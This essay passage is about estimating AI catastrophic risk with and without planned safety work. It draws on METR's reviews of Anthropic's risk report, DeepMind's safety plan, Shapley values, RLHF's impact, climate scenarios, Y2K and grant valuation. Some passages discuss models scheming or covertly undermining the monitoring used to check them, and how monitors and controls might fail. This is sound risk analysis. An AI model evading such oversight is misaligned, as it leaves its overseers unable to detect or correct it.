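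The argument rests mostly on Anthropic's claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check on them. If a model had such capabilities, not having caught it scheming would be weak evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that the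 public version leaves out, and these made them think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR thought that the inherent risk was low and attributed little of the low residual risk to the safeguards. The source of the low risk matters for predicting the risk from later models. For example, two hypothetical companies might each have a residual risk of about 1%. One has an inherent risk of 1.1% and safeguards that remove a tenth of it. The other has an inherent risk of 5% and safeguards that remove four-fifths. If both then build models with an inherent risk of 20% and keep the same safeguards, the first company's residual risk rises to 18% and the second's to only 4%. Both figures assume that the safeguards work as well against more capable models.

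METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also found the risk to be low and gave limited capabilities as a reason. This reason gets weaker with each new generation of models. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported a rating of low, but added that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI was helping. Anthropic thought its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before, and had revised the threshold since its previous risk report. When a safety measure takes effect only above a threshold, its execution probability depends partly on who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it.

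### How much the reviewers could see

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

A month earlier, Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuous access to the company, much like employees have. Anthropic announced on 15 October, within weeks of the promise, that it had started. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six people from METR received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

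However, Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of private data, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

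Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that even this would be too much trust, because METR was too small, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR's public criticism of the risk report counts against the idea that it will say whatever Anthropic wants. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, and nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it concluded that the risk was high.

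### Eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan

Anthropic's risk report is about models that already existed, but the plan Google DeepMind published in April 2025 is for making much more advanced systems safe. An estimate that assumes this plan works is therefore a target risk. Under the plan, the company would try to train its models not to pursue harmful aims, and would also limit the damage they could do if the training failed.

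A critic of company safety plans considered this plan the best available but counted eight conditions it needed, and said there were many more. The critic argued that some were questionable, and that even if each was probably true, it was much less likely that all of them were. If each of the eight has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is 43%. At 80% each, it is 17%.

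As with Carlsmith's six premises, the number of conditions depends on how finely someone divides the plan. The critic acknowledged that what matters is the probability of all the conditions together, and that some of them can hold in more than one way. One condition concerns the "bootstrapper", an AI system that would help to align its more capable successors. The plan can work if people align the bootstrapper, if they could easily spot that it was misaligned, or if it doesn't need to be aligned at all. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would be true 87.5% of the time. In practice they may well fail together, because when a system's aims are hard to see, it is hard both to align the system and to spot that it is misaligned.

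The two lines of defence help in the same way. If training has a 60% chance of working, and the limits on damage would be enough in half of the cases where it doesn't, at least one of them succeeds 80% of the time. The critic welcomed this part of the plan and wanted companies to go further by choosing several measures that depend on different conditions. If all of them failed, the risk of catastrophe would be the default-world estimate, which might be high but is not 100%.

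### What to ask a company about its estimate

A company's board usually hears about risk from the people who run the safeguards. It should ask them which safeguards are working today, and for evidence gathered since each was switched on. A list of safeguards is not enough, because Anthropic missed a gap in one of its own filters for eleven months. The board should also ask what the risk would be if the models were more capable and the safeguards no better, since METR's review suggests that Anthropic's low risk rating is weakest in that case.

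The superalignment team had a public four-year promise of compute, but executives reviewed its budget every three months, and what the team could do depended on that budget. Before relying on such a promise, a safety team has reason to ask who can take the compute away, for what purposes, and whether anyone outside the company would find out. If one sympathetic executive is all that protects it, the estimated probability that the plan is carried out should allow for that executive leaving.

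Regulators are best placed to ask about rivals because they can put the same questions to all of them. A company's estimate may be accurate for its own models but a poor guide to the overall risk. If the risk is 10% when a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40% when a careless one does, and each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 25%. Dickens made a similar point with an imaginary advocate of racing who puts the chance that everyone dies at 50% if Anthropic builds superintelligence and 75% if xAI or Meta does. That advocate could consistently want Anthropic to win but could not call the risk low.

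Amodei would answer that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, so the 40% isn't fixed. Other companies published safety policies after Anthropic did, which supports him, but Chan found those policies much less strict. If Amodei is right, rivals should now be copying Anthropic's stricter filters and its access for outside evaluators, and a regulator can check whether they are. They might also copy its decision to drop the commitment to pause.

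Boards, staff and regulators should ask for the estimate without the planned work and compare it with the level of risk they are willing to accept. If the company in the earlier example would accept a 6% risk, it could use its new model now and build the better monitor afterwards. If it would accept only 2%, it would have to wait until the better monitor was working.

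## Working out what would happen without the plan

The risk if a company drops its planned work is usually harder to estimate than the risk if it carries the work out. A company can describe in detail the monitor it plans to build, because its engineers have designed it. To estimate the risk if the company doesn't build the monitor, someone has to work out what the engineers would do instead, who else might build one, and how rivals and regulators would behave in the meantime. This scenario should match the real world up to the day the company drops the plan.

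### What happens when people drop a plan

Displacement is the part of a plan's result that others would have produced anyway, or that the plan takes away from other work. In the example of the test for hidden aims, the risk is 10% with the test, 40% without it, and 50% if nobody adds anything to existing safety work. The ten-point difference between 50% and 40% might come from work that would be done without the test.

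| If the team drops the test | Average effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| Another laboratory builds a cruder test, later | −6 points |
| The team's staff do other safety work | −3 points |
| The team's funder supports another project | −2 points |
| A government with no test to rely on demands inspections | −1 point |
| Rival companies, unable to check one another's models, race harder | +2 points |

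Someone who considered only the other laboratory would put the default-world estimate at 44% and credit the test with 34 points instead of 30. The last row has the opposite effect, and people who are sceptical of a plan tend to forget such effects.

If another team would do the same work equally well but later, the plan's only effect is to get the work done sooner. Suppose the other laboratory would produce an equally good test two years after the first team, and there is a 25% chance that dangerous systems appear in between. The first team's test then reduces risk by 30 points in 25% of cases and by nothing in the rest, for an average reduction of 7.5 points.

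A plan can also change how other funders spend their money. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. If the charity had spent nothing, a government department would have spent $500,000 on nets. Because of the charity, the department instead spends that $500,000 on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is therefore $1 million, minus the $500,000 of nets the department would have bought, plus $250,000 for what the department did instead, for a total of $750,000.

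How far others would fill a gap varies widely. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that when it pulled out, the field's funding collapsed and experts had to look for other careers, even though the danger of nuclear war was rising. Anyone who had assumed that other donors would step in would have badly underestimated how much the foundation's funding mattered. Others are more likely to fill the gap when a technique is commercially valuable, because several companies will want it whether or not a particular researcher works on it.

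### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano is one of the few researchers who have published an estimate of this kind about their own work. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people would rate highly. Some AI safety researchers came to think this work had done harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous ones closer.

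In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He thought the benefit of RLHF was that it let researchers move on to harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. The more ambitious methods he hoped to try, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same ingredients as RLHF.

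In a footnote added long after the post, he guessed "wildly" that he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, but not among the top ten.

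A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if other people would have done the work anyway, it "must have been net-neutral". Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He thought this was the main effect anyone had in most of science and engineering. On this view, if others would have done the work later, its benefit and harm are limited to the effects of doing it sooner, but the two need not cancel. The benefit of an extra year to study the weaknesses of RLHF might be larger or smaller than the harm from chatbots arriving a year earlier.

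The benefit and the harm have to be measured against the same picture of the world without the project. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled that other defenders of RLHF had told him their work might well not happen without them. Someone who assumes this when counting the benefits, but assumes others would eagerly do the work instead when counting the harms, can make almost any project look good. Christiano said he had always thought somebody would develop RLHF sooner or later.

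A head start also matters only if researchers use it. Christiano thought the best argument that his research had little effect was that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for RLHF to be developed anyway and worked on something better suited to small models. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

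Habryka's main objection was about the size of the harm. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable. He attributed the success to ChatGPT's easy chat format and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

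Habryka and Christiano's apparent disagreement about the default world was mostly a misunderstanding about what counted as AI investment. Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he would probably agree. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was 8–16 weeks. Both are much larger than Christiano's estimate of a few days because they are about the whole product, not one researcher's part in it.

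Microsoft provided a partial test in early 2023 when it released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for its hostility to users. Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method instead of RLHF. If so, Sydney was something like what companies would have built without Christiano's research, and Habryka thought the product was "economically unviable". Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models made without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Even a fair test of the next best method would have left some doubt, because without RLHF, companies would have put much more work into improving that method.

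### Why claims from several plans can't be added

Each estimate so far has been for one person or team, holding everyone else's choices fixed. Adding several of these estimates together causes problems. Suppose a risk would be 40% without either of two plans, and people carry out both. In the first case, either plan alone would cut the risk to 20%, and both together do no better. In the second case, neither plan would do anything alone, but both together cut the risk to 20%.

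| | Case one: either is enough | Case two: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither plan | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with one plan | 20% | 40% |
| Risk with both plans | 20% | 20% |
| Counterfactual impact of each plan, given the other | 0 points | 20 points |
| Sum of the two impacts | 0 points | 40 points |
| Actual reduction | 20 points | 20 points |

In case two, each team can truthfully tell its funders that it reduced the risk by 20 percentage points. A funder who supported both teams and added up their claims would conclude that no risk remained, but the risk is still 20%. In case one, neither team can truthfully claim to have made a difference, although together they halved the risk.

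Christiano had raised a similar objection to Habryka. He argued that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit for AI investment, and OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the invention of better model designs each deserved as much, their effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. A commenter replied that giving each cause so much credit isn't always a mistake. If a company has two founders and neither would have started it alone, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, but the two impacts can't be added together.

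The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, does add up. The topic page *Shapley values* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it loosely as an average of counterfactual impacts over every way in which the participants could have come together. To calculate it, imagine the plans joining one at a time, note how much each lowers the risk when it joins, and average over all the possible orders. With two plans there are only two orders:

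Shapley value of A = ½ × (effect of A alone) + ½ × (extra effect of A once B is in place)

In case one, each plan's average is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0, and in case two it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20. Each plan gets 10 points in both cases, and the two shares add up to the 20-point fall in risk.

### The argument over Shapley values

Sempere wants people who are trying to do good to aim for a high Shapley value per dollar instead of a high counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and the usual measure leaves nobody responsible for calculus. The Shapley value gives them half the credit each. Similarly, if ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first release causes all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value makes each responsible for a tenth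 of the damage. AI companies that defend building risky systems by saying their rivals would build them anyway are making the same excuse.

He also argues that counterfactual reasoning leads people to worse choices. In an example he credits to Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If both back the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both donations. That is more than 10, so if each wants the largest counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. If they compared Shapley values, they would choose the separate projects, where each is credited with 10 units rather than 7.5.

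Sempere's mathematical argument is that only one formula satisfies a few simple requirements. The shares must add up to the total, people who contribute equally must get equal shares, someone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and the order in which people act must not matter. (Mathematicians usually state the last of these as a rule about adding up separate games.)

One commenter replied with a version of Alice and Bob's story in which Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can do 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she follows a simple use of the Shapley value, she chooses the 10, which leaves the world worse off. Another commenter thought this misused the method, because a payment that can't be undone is part of the situation and no longer a choice to share credit for. If Bob's money is treated that way, Alice gets credit for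 the full 15 when she completes the project.

That repair makes the Shapley value equal to the counterfactual impact whenever everyone else has already decided, so the dispute is about how often they have. Defenders point out that large funders respond to one another every year, so a grant that looks settled today may depend on what other donors did last year. *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, a later defence of the method, calls it "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. That is too strong as advice about what to do, because a group could carry out the second plan in case one purely for its share of the Shapley credit, after the first plan was already in place, and the risk would stay at 20%.

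The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. Sempere describes a small charity whose reminders lead an extra 500,000 people to get the vaccines that an Indian state offers. If the government is one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If ten separate agencies were all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, though it sent the same reminders to the same people. The shares also quickly become harder to calculate as the number of participants grows, since ten participants can join in more than 3.6 million different orders.

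For deciding whether to go ahead with a plan, it is better to use the counterfactual impact weighted by how likely the other plan is. If the chance of the other plan is *q*, a plan removes 20 × (1 − *q*) points on average in case one and 20 × *q* in case two. With a 20% chance of the other plan, that is 16 points in case one and 4 in case two. At 50% it is 10 points in both cases, the same as the Shapley value. So with two plans, the Shapley value is the right basis for the decision only for someone who thinks the other plan has a 50% chance. It is still useful afterwards for dividing credit among projects, because the total credit cannot exceed what they achieved together.

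### "Business as usual" in climate forecasts

Displacement makes plans look less important than planners think they are. An estimate of the world without a plan can also be wrong because it assumes nobody will respond to the danger. This error affected climate forecasts for most of a decade. A scenario called RCP8.5, published in 2011, had global carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripling and coal use rising fivefold by 2100, leading to about 4.5°C of warming. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, at around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, but many people who used it described it as "business as usual".

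In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in the journal *Nature* to scientists presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, since clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Mann (2020) disputed this the same month in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. He contrasted Hausfather's business-as-usual estimate of about 3°C of warming with the 3–5°C usually cited from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

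In 2026 the researchers who prepare scenarios for the next IPCC report dropped RCP8.5 and its successor as implausible. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather, Peters and Forster replied in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario had never been likely, even without climate policy, and that the world had also made progress. The new middle scenario, which roughly follows current policies, gives 2.8°C of warming. If RCP8.5 is the baseline, policy and technology have prevented 1.7°C. But the scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C, so 0.7°C is a more defensible figure. The other 1°C is the difference between a worst case and an average one, not an effect of policy or technology.

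Even the 0.7°C figure depends on a default world that nobody can observe. The scenarios behind the 3.5°C average come from a collection published in 2022, and some already include part of the fall in clean energy prices, so 0.7°C probably understates the progress a little. It is also unclear which efforts to leave out of the default world. Solar power became cheap after American government research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and heavy Chinese investment more recently. A world "without climate policy" might include all of this support or none of it. The effect of the Paris Agreement of 2015 is also hard to isolate, because clean energy would have kept getting cheaper without it.

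The high scenario looks less plausible in hindsight than it did at the time. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather recalls that around 2010 many researchers expected about 4°C of warming. A 2008 paper criticised scenarios in which economies decarbonised on their own as "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". Hausfather concludes that it is "to a large degree unknowable" how much of the improvement in the outlook came from real progress and how much from implausible original assumptions.

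A no-further-effort estimate for AI can mislead in the same way if people treat it as a forecast. It also goes out of date, as Karnofsky's 2023 estimate has. Climate Action Tracker's figure for warming under existing policies and action fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, because each year's new policies became part of the next year's "current" ones. An estimate of AI risk can fall for the same reason, even if nobody has changed their mind.

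### Lowering a risk and finding that it was lower

Ord uses climate change to show that a risk estimate might fall either because people reduced the risk or because scientists learned that it was smaller than they had feared. He credits humanity's response for emissions being lower than they would have been with business as usual. The second reason applies to climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC thought it was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, a range that had barely changed in 40 years. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely even though nobody made the climate less sensitive.

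The history of RCP8.5 complicates his first example. Part of the apparent fall in emissions came from learning that the old "business as usual" estimate had been too high to begin with. Re-estimating the old default world with what people know now separates this correction from the real fall. Many people once described that world as warming by 4.5°C. Today's estimate for the same world is 3.5°C, compared with 2.8°C for the actual world.

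Suppose a forecaster estimated in 2024 that the risk from AI would be 40% without a planned safety programme, and in 2026, with the programme under way, puts the risk at 25%. At most seven points of that 15-point fall came from the programme. The other eight came from learning that AI systems are easier to monitor than anyone expected, which lowered the forecaster's estimate of the risk without the programme to 32%. If new evidence had instead raised that estimate to 50%, the programme would deserve credit for 25 points, even though the stated risk had fallen by only 15.

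### Prevention or false alarm

The year-2000 computer problem shows how hard it can be to work out what would have happened without a plan. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists what people feared: power cuts, a failed water supply, lost bank records, and planes in trouble in the air. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, by some estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

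The economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money was wasted. The work had prevented some fairly minor problems and brought some side benefits, but he thought the evidence available by early 1999 already favoured a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", or repairing systems when they broke. Sceptics could point to countries such as Russia and South Korea, which had done little and also had a quiet new year. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* rejects that comparison because software makers sent their corrections all over the world, so other people's preparations protected those who had made none.

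A quiet night was bound to leave this unsettled. Take someone who thought in 1999 that the problem was as likely to be serious as not. If it was serious and the repairs were thorough, there was a 95% chance of a quiet night. If it was a false alarm, a quiet night was certain. Afterwards, the probability that the problem had been serious is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%

so the outcome has taught this person almost nothing. A country that made no repairs and got none from elsewhere would be much more informative. If a serious problem would have left it with only a 10% chance of a quiet night, a quiet night there brings the probability down to 9%. But if there was a 70% chance that other countries' corrections protected it completely, its chance of a quiet night was 73% even with a serious problem, and the probability falls only to 42%.

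A record of the faults engineers found, and what each would have done, is better evidence of what would have happened without the work than a quiet night is. The Conversation cites code reviews and preparedness exercises as proof that the faults would have caused much more trouble if left alone. Such evidence doesn't show that fixing everything in advance was worth the price, so Quiggin's preference for waiting could be right even if the faults were real. For AI safety work, the equivalent is to log each dangerous action that a monitor blocks and test, in a sealed environment, what would have followed. Without such a log, ten quiet years would be consistent both with the monitors having worked and with their having been unnecessary.

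### Forecasts that provoke a response

The warnings about the year 2000 helped bring about the repairs, so if the danger was real, they helped prevent what they predicted. A published estimate of AI risk may have the same effect on a smaller scale. In a simple example, the risk is 50% if governments do nothing and 20% if they respond, and the chance of a response is 1.2 times the figure a respected forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the chance of a response is 60% and the real risk is 32%. If the forecaster publishes 32% instead, fewer people are alarmed, the chance of a response drops to about 38%, and the real risk is over 38%. The published figure matches the real risk only if it is about 37%.

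The forecaster can avoid this puzzle by publishing the 50% and the 20% along with the condition each one assumes. People's reactions won't make either figure wrong, but they will change the overall estimate because it takes those reactions into account.

People may respond to a danger less strongly than they should. Before Covid, Ord expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did to some extent for a few months, but then the response split along national and political lines. Biosecurity specialists had been preparing for a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments overspend on preparing for the next pandemic for a while and then forget about it, but Ord thinks there was no panic stage. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Yet several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected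 them to take at least two. A default world for AI should therefore include people responding to danger, but it shouldn't assume that their response will be proportionate.

One way to handle this is to make the response a separate step in the estimate. A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book did this when estimating the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger listed five ways disaster might be avoided and multiplied the probabilities that each would fail, judging each on the assumption that the others had failed.

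| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2.6%. Without the fourth row, which covers the response of companies and governments, the result would be 6.5%, so the blogger's belief that people will react to a scare cuts the estimate by more than half. A reader who thinks 60% is too hopeful can use 40% instead and keep the other numbers, which gives 3.9%.

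The 60% combines the chance that a misaligned system fails visibly before it succeeds with the chance that people then act. It could mean an 80% chance of such a near miss and a 75% chance that people respond to one. A campaign for better emergency powers could raise only the second figure. If that figure rose from 75% to 90%, the total risk would fall from 2.6% to 1.8%.

Events can change the estimate for this step separately from the others. A different blogger, revising a personal estimate in 2026, had become more hopeful that people would identify and stop a misaligned system after a series of AI security incidents drew attention from companies and officials, but still gave that outcome only a 30% chance. The overall risk estimate, before adjusting for other forecasters' views, rose from 37.5% to 42.2% because the blogger had become more pessimistic about other steps.

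## How a funder can use an estimate that assumes the grant succeeds

An estimate of the risk if a plan succeeds is more useful to a funder than to most other people, because a funder can improve the plan's odds by paying for the work. The estimate alone doesn't give the value of a grant, because the team might fail even with the money or succeed without it.

### From 30 points to less than one

Suppose a team asks for $3 million to build the test for hidden aims and get companies to adopt it. The application puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% without the test and 10% with it. To value the grant, the funder should compare the overall risk in two cases:

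Risk without the grant = P₀ × R₁ + (1 − P₀) × R₀

Risk with the grant = P₁ × R₁ + (1 − P₁) × R₀

P₀ and P₁ are the execution probabilities without and with the grant, and R₀ and R₁ are the risks without and with the plan. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (P₁ − P₀) × (R₀ − R₁), or in words:

risk removed by the grant = rise in execution probability due to the grant × causal effect of the plan

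The table applies this to the application, adding one correction at a time.

| What the funder allows for | Calculation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the application's own claim | 40% − 10% | 30 points |
| The grant raises the execution probability only from 5% to 15% | 0.10 × 30 | 3 points |
| Half of the claimed fall comes from safer worlds, not from the plan | 0.10 × 15 | 1.5 points |
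| Another funder would have paid with 50% probability | 0.05 × 15 | 0.75 points |

The 5% in the second row is the chance of success if nobody funds the team. If there is a 50% chance that another funder would pay, the chance of success without this grant is 10%, midway between 5% and 15%, so the grant raises it by 5 percentage points. The final result is one-fortieth of the figure in the application.

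The formula leaves out anything a failed project achieves, such as training researchers who go on to do useful work. The effect used in the formula must also be the plan's effect in futures where it succeeds only because of the grant. If those are mostly futures where companies are already cautious and the test removes less risk, an average over all futures will be too high.

The formula multiplies two terms, so the funder should look hardest at whichever could be wrong by the largest factor. On the applicant's own figures, the plan can't remove more than 40 points, so the estimated 15-point fall in risk is too low by a factor of 2.7 at most. That fall was the application's headline figure, but the rise in execution probability is much less certain, because it is the difference between two small guesses. If the chance of success with funding is 30% instead of 15%, the grant removes about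 1.9 points. If it is 6%, the grant removes less than a tenth of a point.

A small reduction in risk can still justify the grant if other uses of the money would achieve less. The $3 million grant would remove 0.75 points, while the funder's next best option, at 0.1 points per million dollars, would remove 0.3 points for the same money. The test would remain the better choice as long as the grant raised the execution probability by more than 2 points, so the funder doesn't need to know the exact rise. These invented figures are generous, though. By the same calculation, 60 such grants would remove 45 points, which is more than the total risk of 40.

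The charity evaluator GiveWell recently applied a large discount of this kind and still approved the largest grant in its history. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the grant, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional, mainly because another large funder, the Global Fund, would otherwise have bought and delivered some. After this discount, GiveWell estimated that the grant was about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, above its funding minimum of 6 times.

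### Money that someone else would have paid

For each place, GiveWell estimates the chance that another funder would step in. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) compares two sites for a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay in its place in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. In Sokoto, it rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and in Togo about 11 times.

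GiveWell assumes that the Global Fund's alternative use of the displaced money is about 14% as valuable as the malaria medicine. Displacement then removes about 17% of the programme's value in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. This difference would bring Togo down from 30 to about 16, so other differences must explain the rest of the gap. In the test's example, suppose the other funder would spend the money it saved on a project that removes 0.5 points. There is a 50% chance of this, which adds 0.25 points and raises the grant's value from 0.75 points to 1.

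When a reader asked whether GiveWell pulled such percentages "out of a hat", a staff member agreed that they were subjective guesses. GiveWell has sometimes checked them by following up on projects that went unfunded. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) covers five net campaigns that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not pay for. Other funders eventually committed money to all five, but they filled only one funding gap quickly. Two campaigns ran six to nine months late, another ran at least 18 months late, and the fifth, in Cameroon, was still delayed after about three years. In Sierra Leone, the delay meant that the campaign took place during an Ebola outbreak.

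Five cases are very few, and GiveWell had not fully investigated whether lack of money caused the delays. But they suggest that it isn't enough to ask whether someone else would have paid, because that money might come three years later. A funder of AI safety research could build a similar record by checking what happened to the applicants it rejected.

A grant can also draw in other people's money. In a made-up case in GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 and persuades a government to add another $5,000, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's $5,000 would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. A donor to Bengio's LawZero who hopes that governments will add to the gift should likewise subtract what the government money would otherwise have achieved. GiveWell (2011) also warned that when a donor seems to have attracted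 a lot of outside money, the other funder may have been willing to pay for everything and persuaded the donor to cover part of the cost.

### How accurate grantmakers are

Two large funders have checked their forecasts of what grants would achieve. Staff at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, often attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a milestone within a year. They had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, and Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false. These were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. The clearest exception was predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them.

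GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell was often too optimistic about how long things would take, and slightly too optimistic about events it thought likely. It was slightly too pessimistic about events it thought unlikely. Its forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of those events happened. Open Philanthropy's lowest forecasts were also too low, averaging 6%, while 12% of those events happened.

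Grantmakers can be well calibrated without being able to tell which grants will succeed. The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. Prieto notes that the staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also usually scored their own predictions, and hundreds of overdue ones had no score.

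A more serious gap for the worked case is that these records cover only grants the funder made, so the funder can use them to test an estimate like the 15% but not one like the 5%. Many of the predictions were also about hiring or renewals rather than the problem the grant was meant to solve. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, though its grantmakers still make predictions about their grants. It doesn't seem to have published newer accuracy figures.

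Applicants are probably much less accurate. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead researchers of newly registered medical trials how likely they were to reach three goals.

| Goal | Average forecast | How often it happened | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant result in favour of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 104 |
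| Recruiting as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 281 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 536 |

Only about one in six of the invited researchers took part. But they were answering a survey with no grant at stake, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The success rate of similar trials would have predicted recruitment and timing more accurately than the researchers did, though they had some ability to tell which trials would produce a positive result. A funder might therefore listen to applicants about the science and rely on past records for the schedule.

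Estimates of a grant's full value are harder to check, even in global health. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, from June 2026, describes four reviews of past grants. A vaccination programme was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected. A $65 million programme of chlorine dispensers had about a third of the expected users. A net campaign performed as predicted. The fourth grant funded advice to the Tanzanian government on treating pneumonia, and GiveWell could not be sure how much of the result was due to the grant, because the government was already working towards the same goal. AI safety has much less data, so if a funder calculates 0.75 points, the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

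### A programme that changed course

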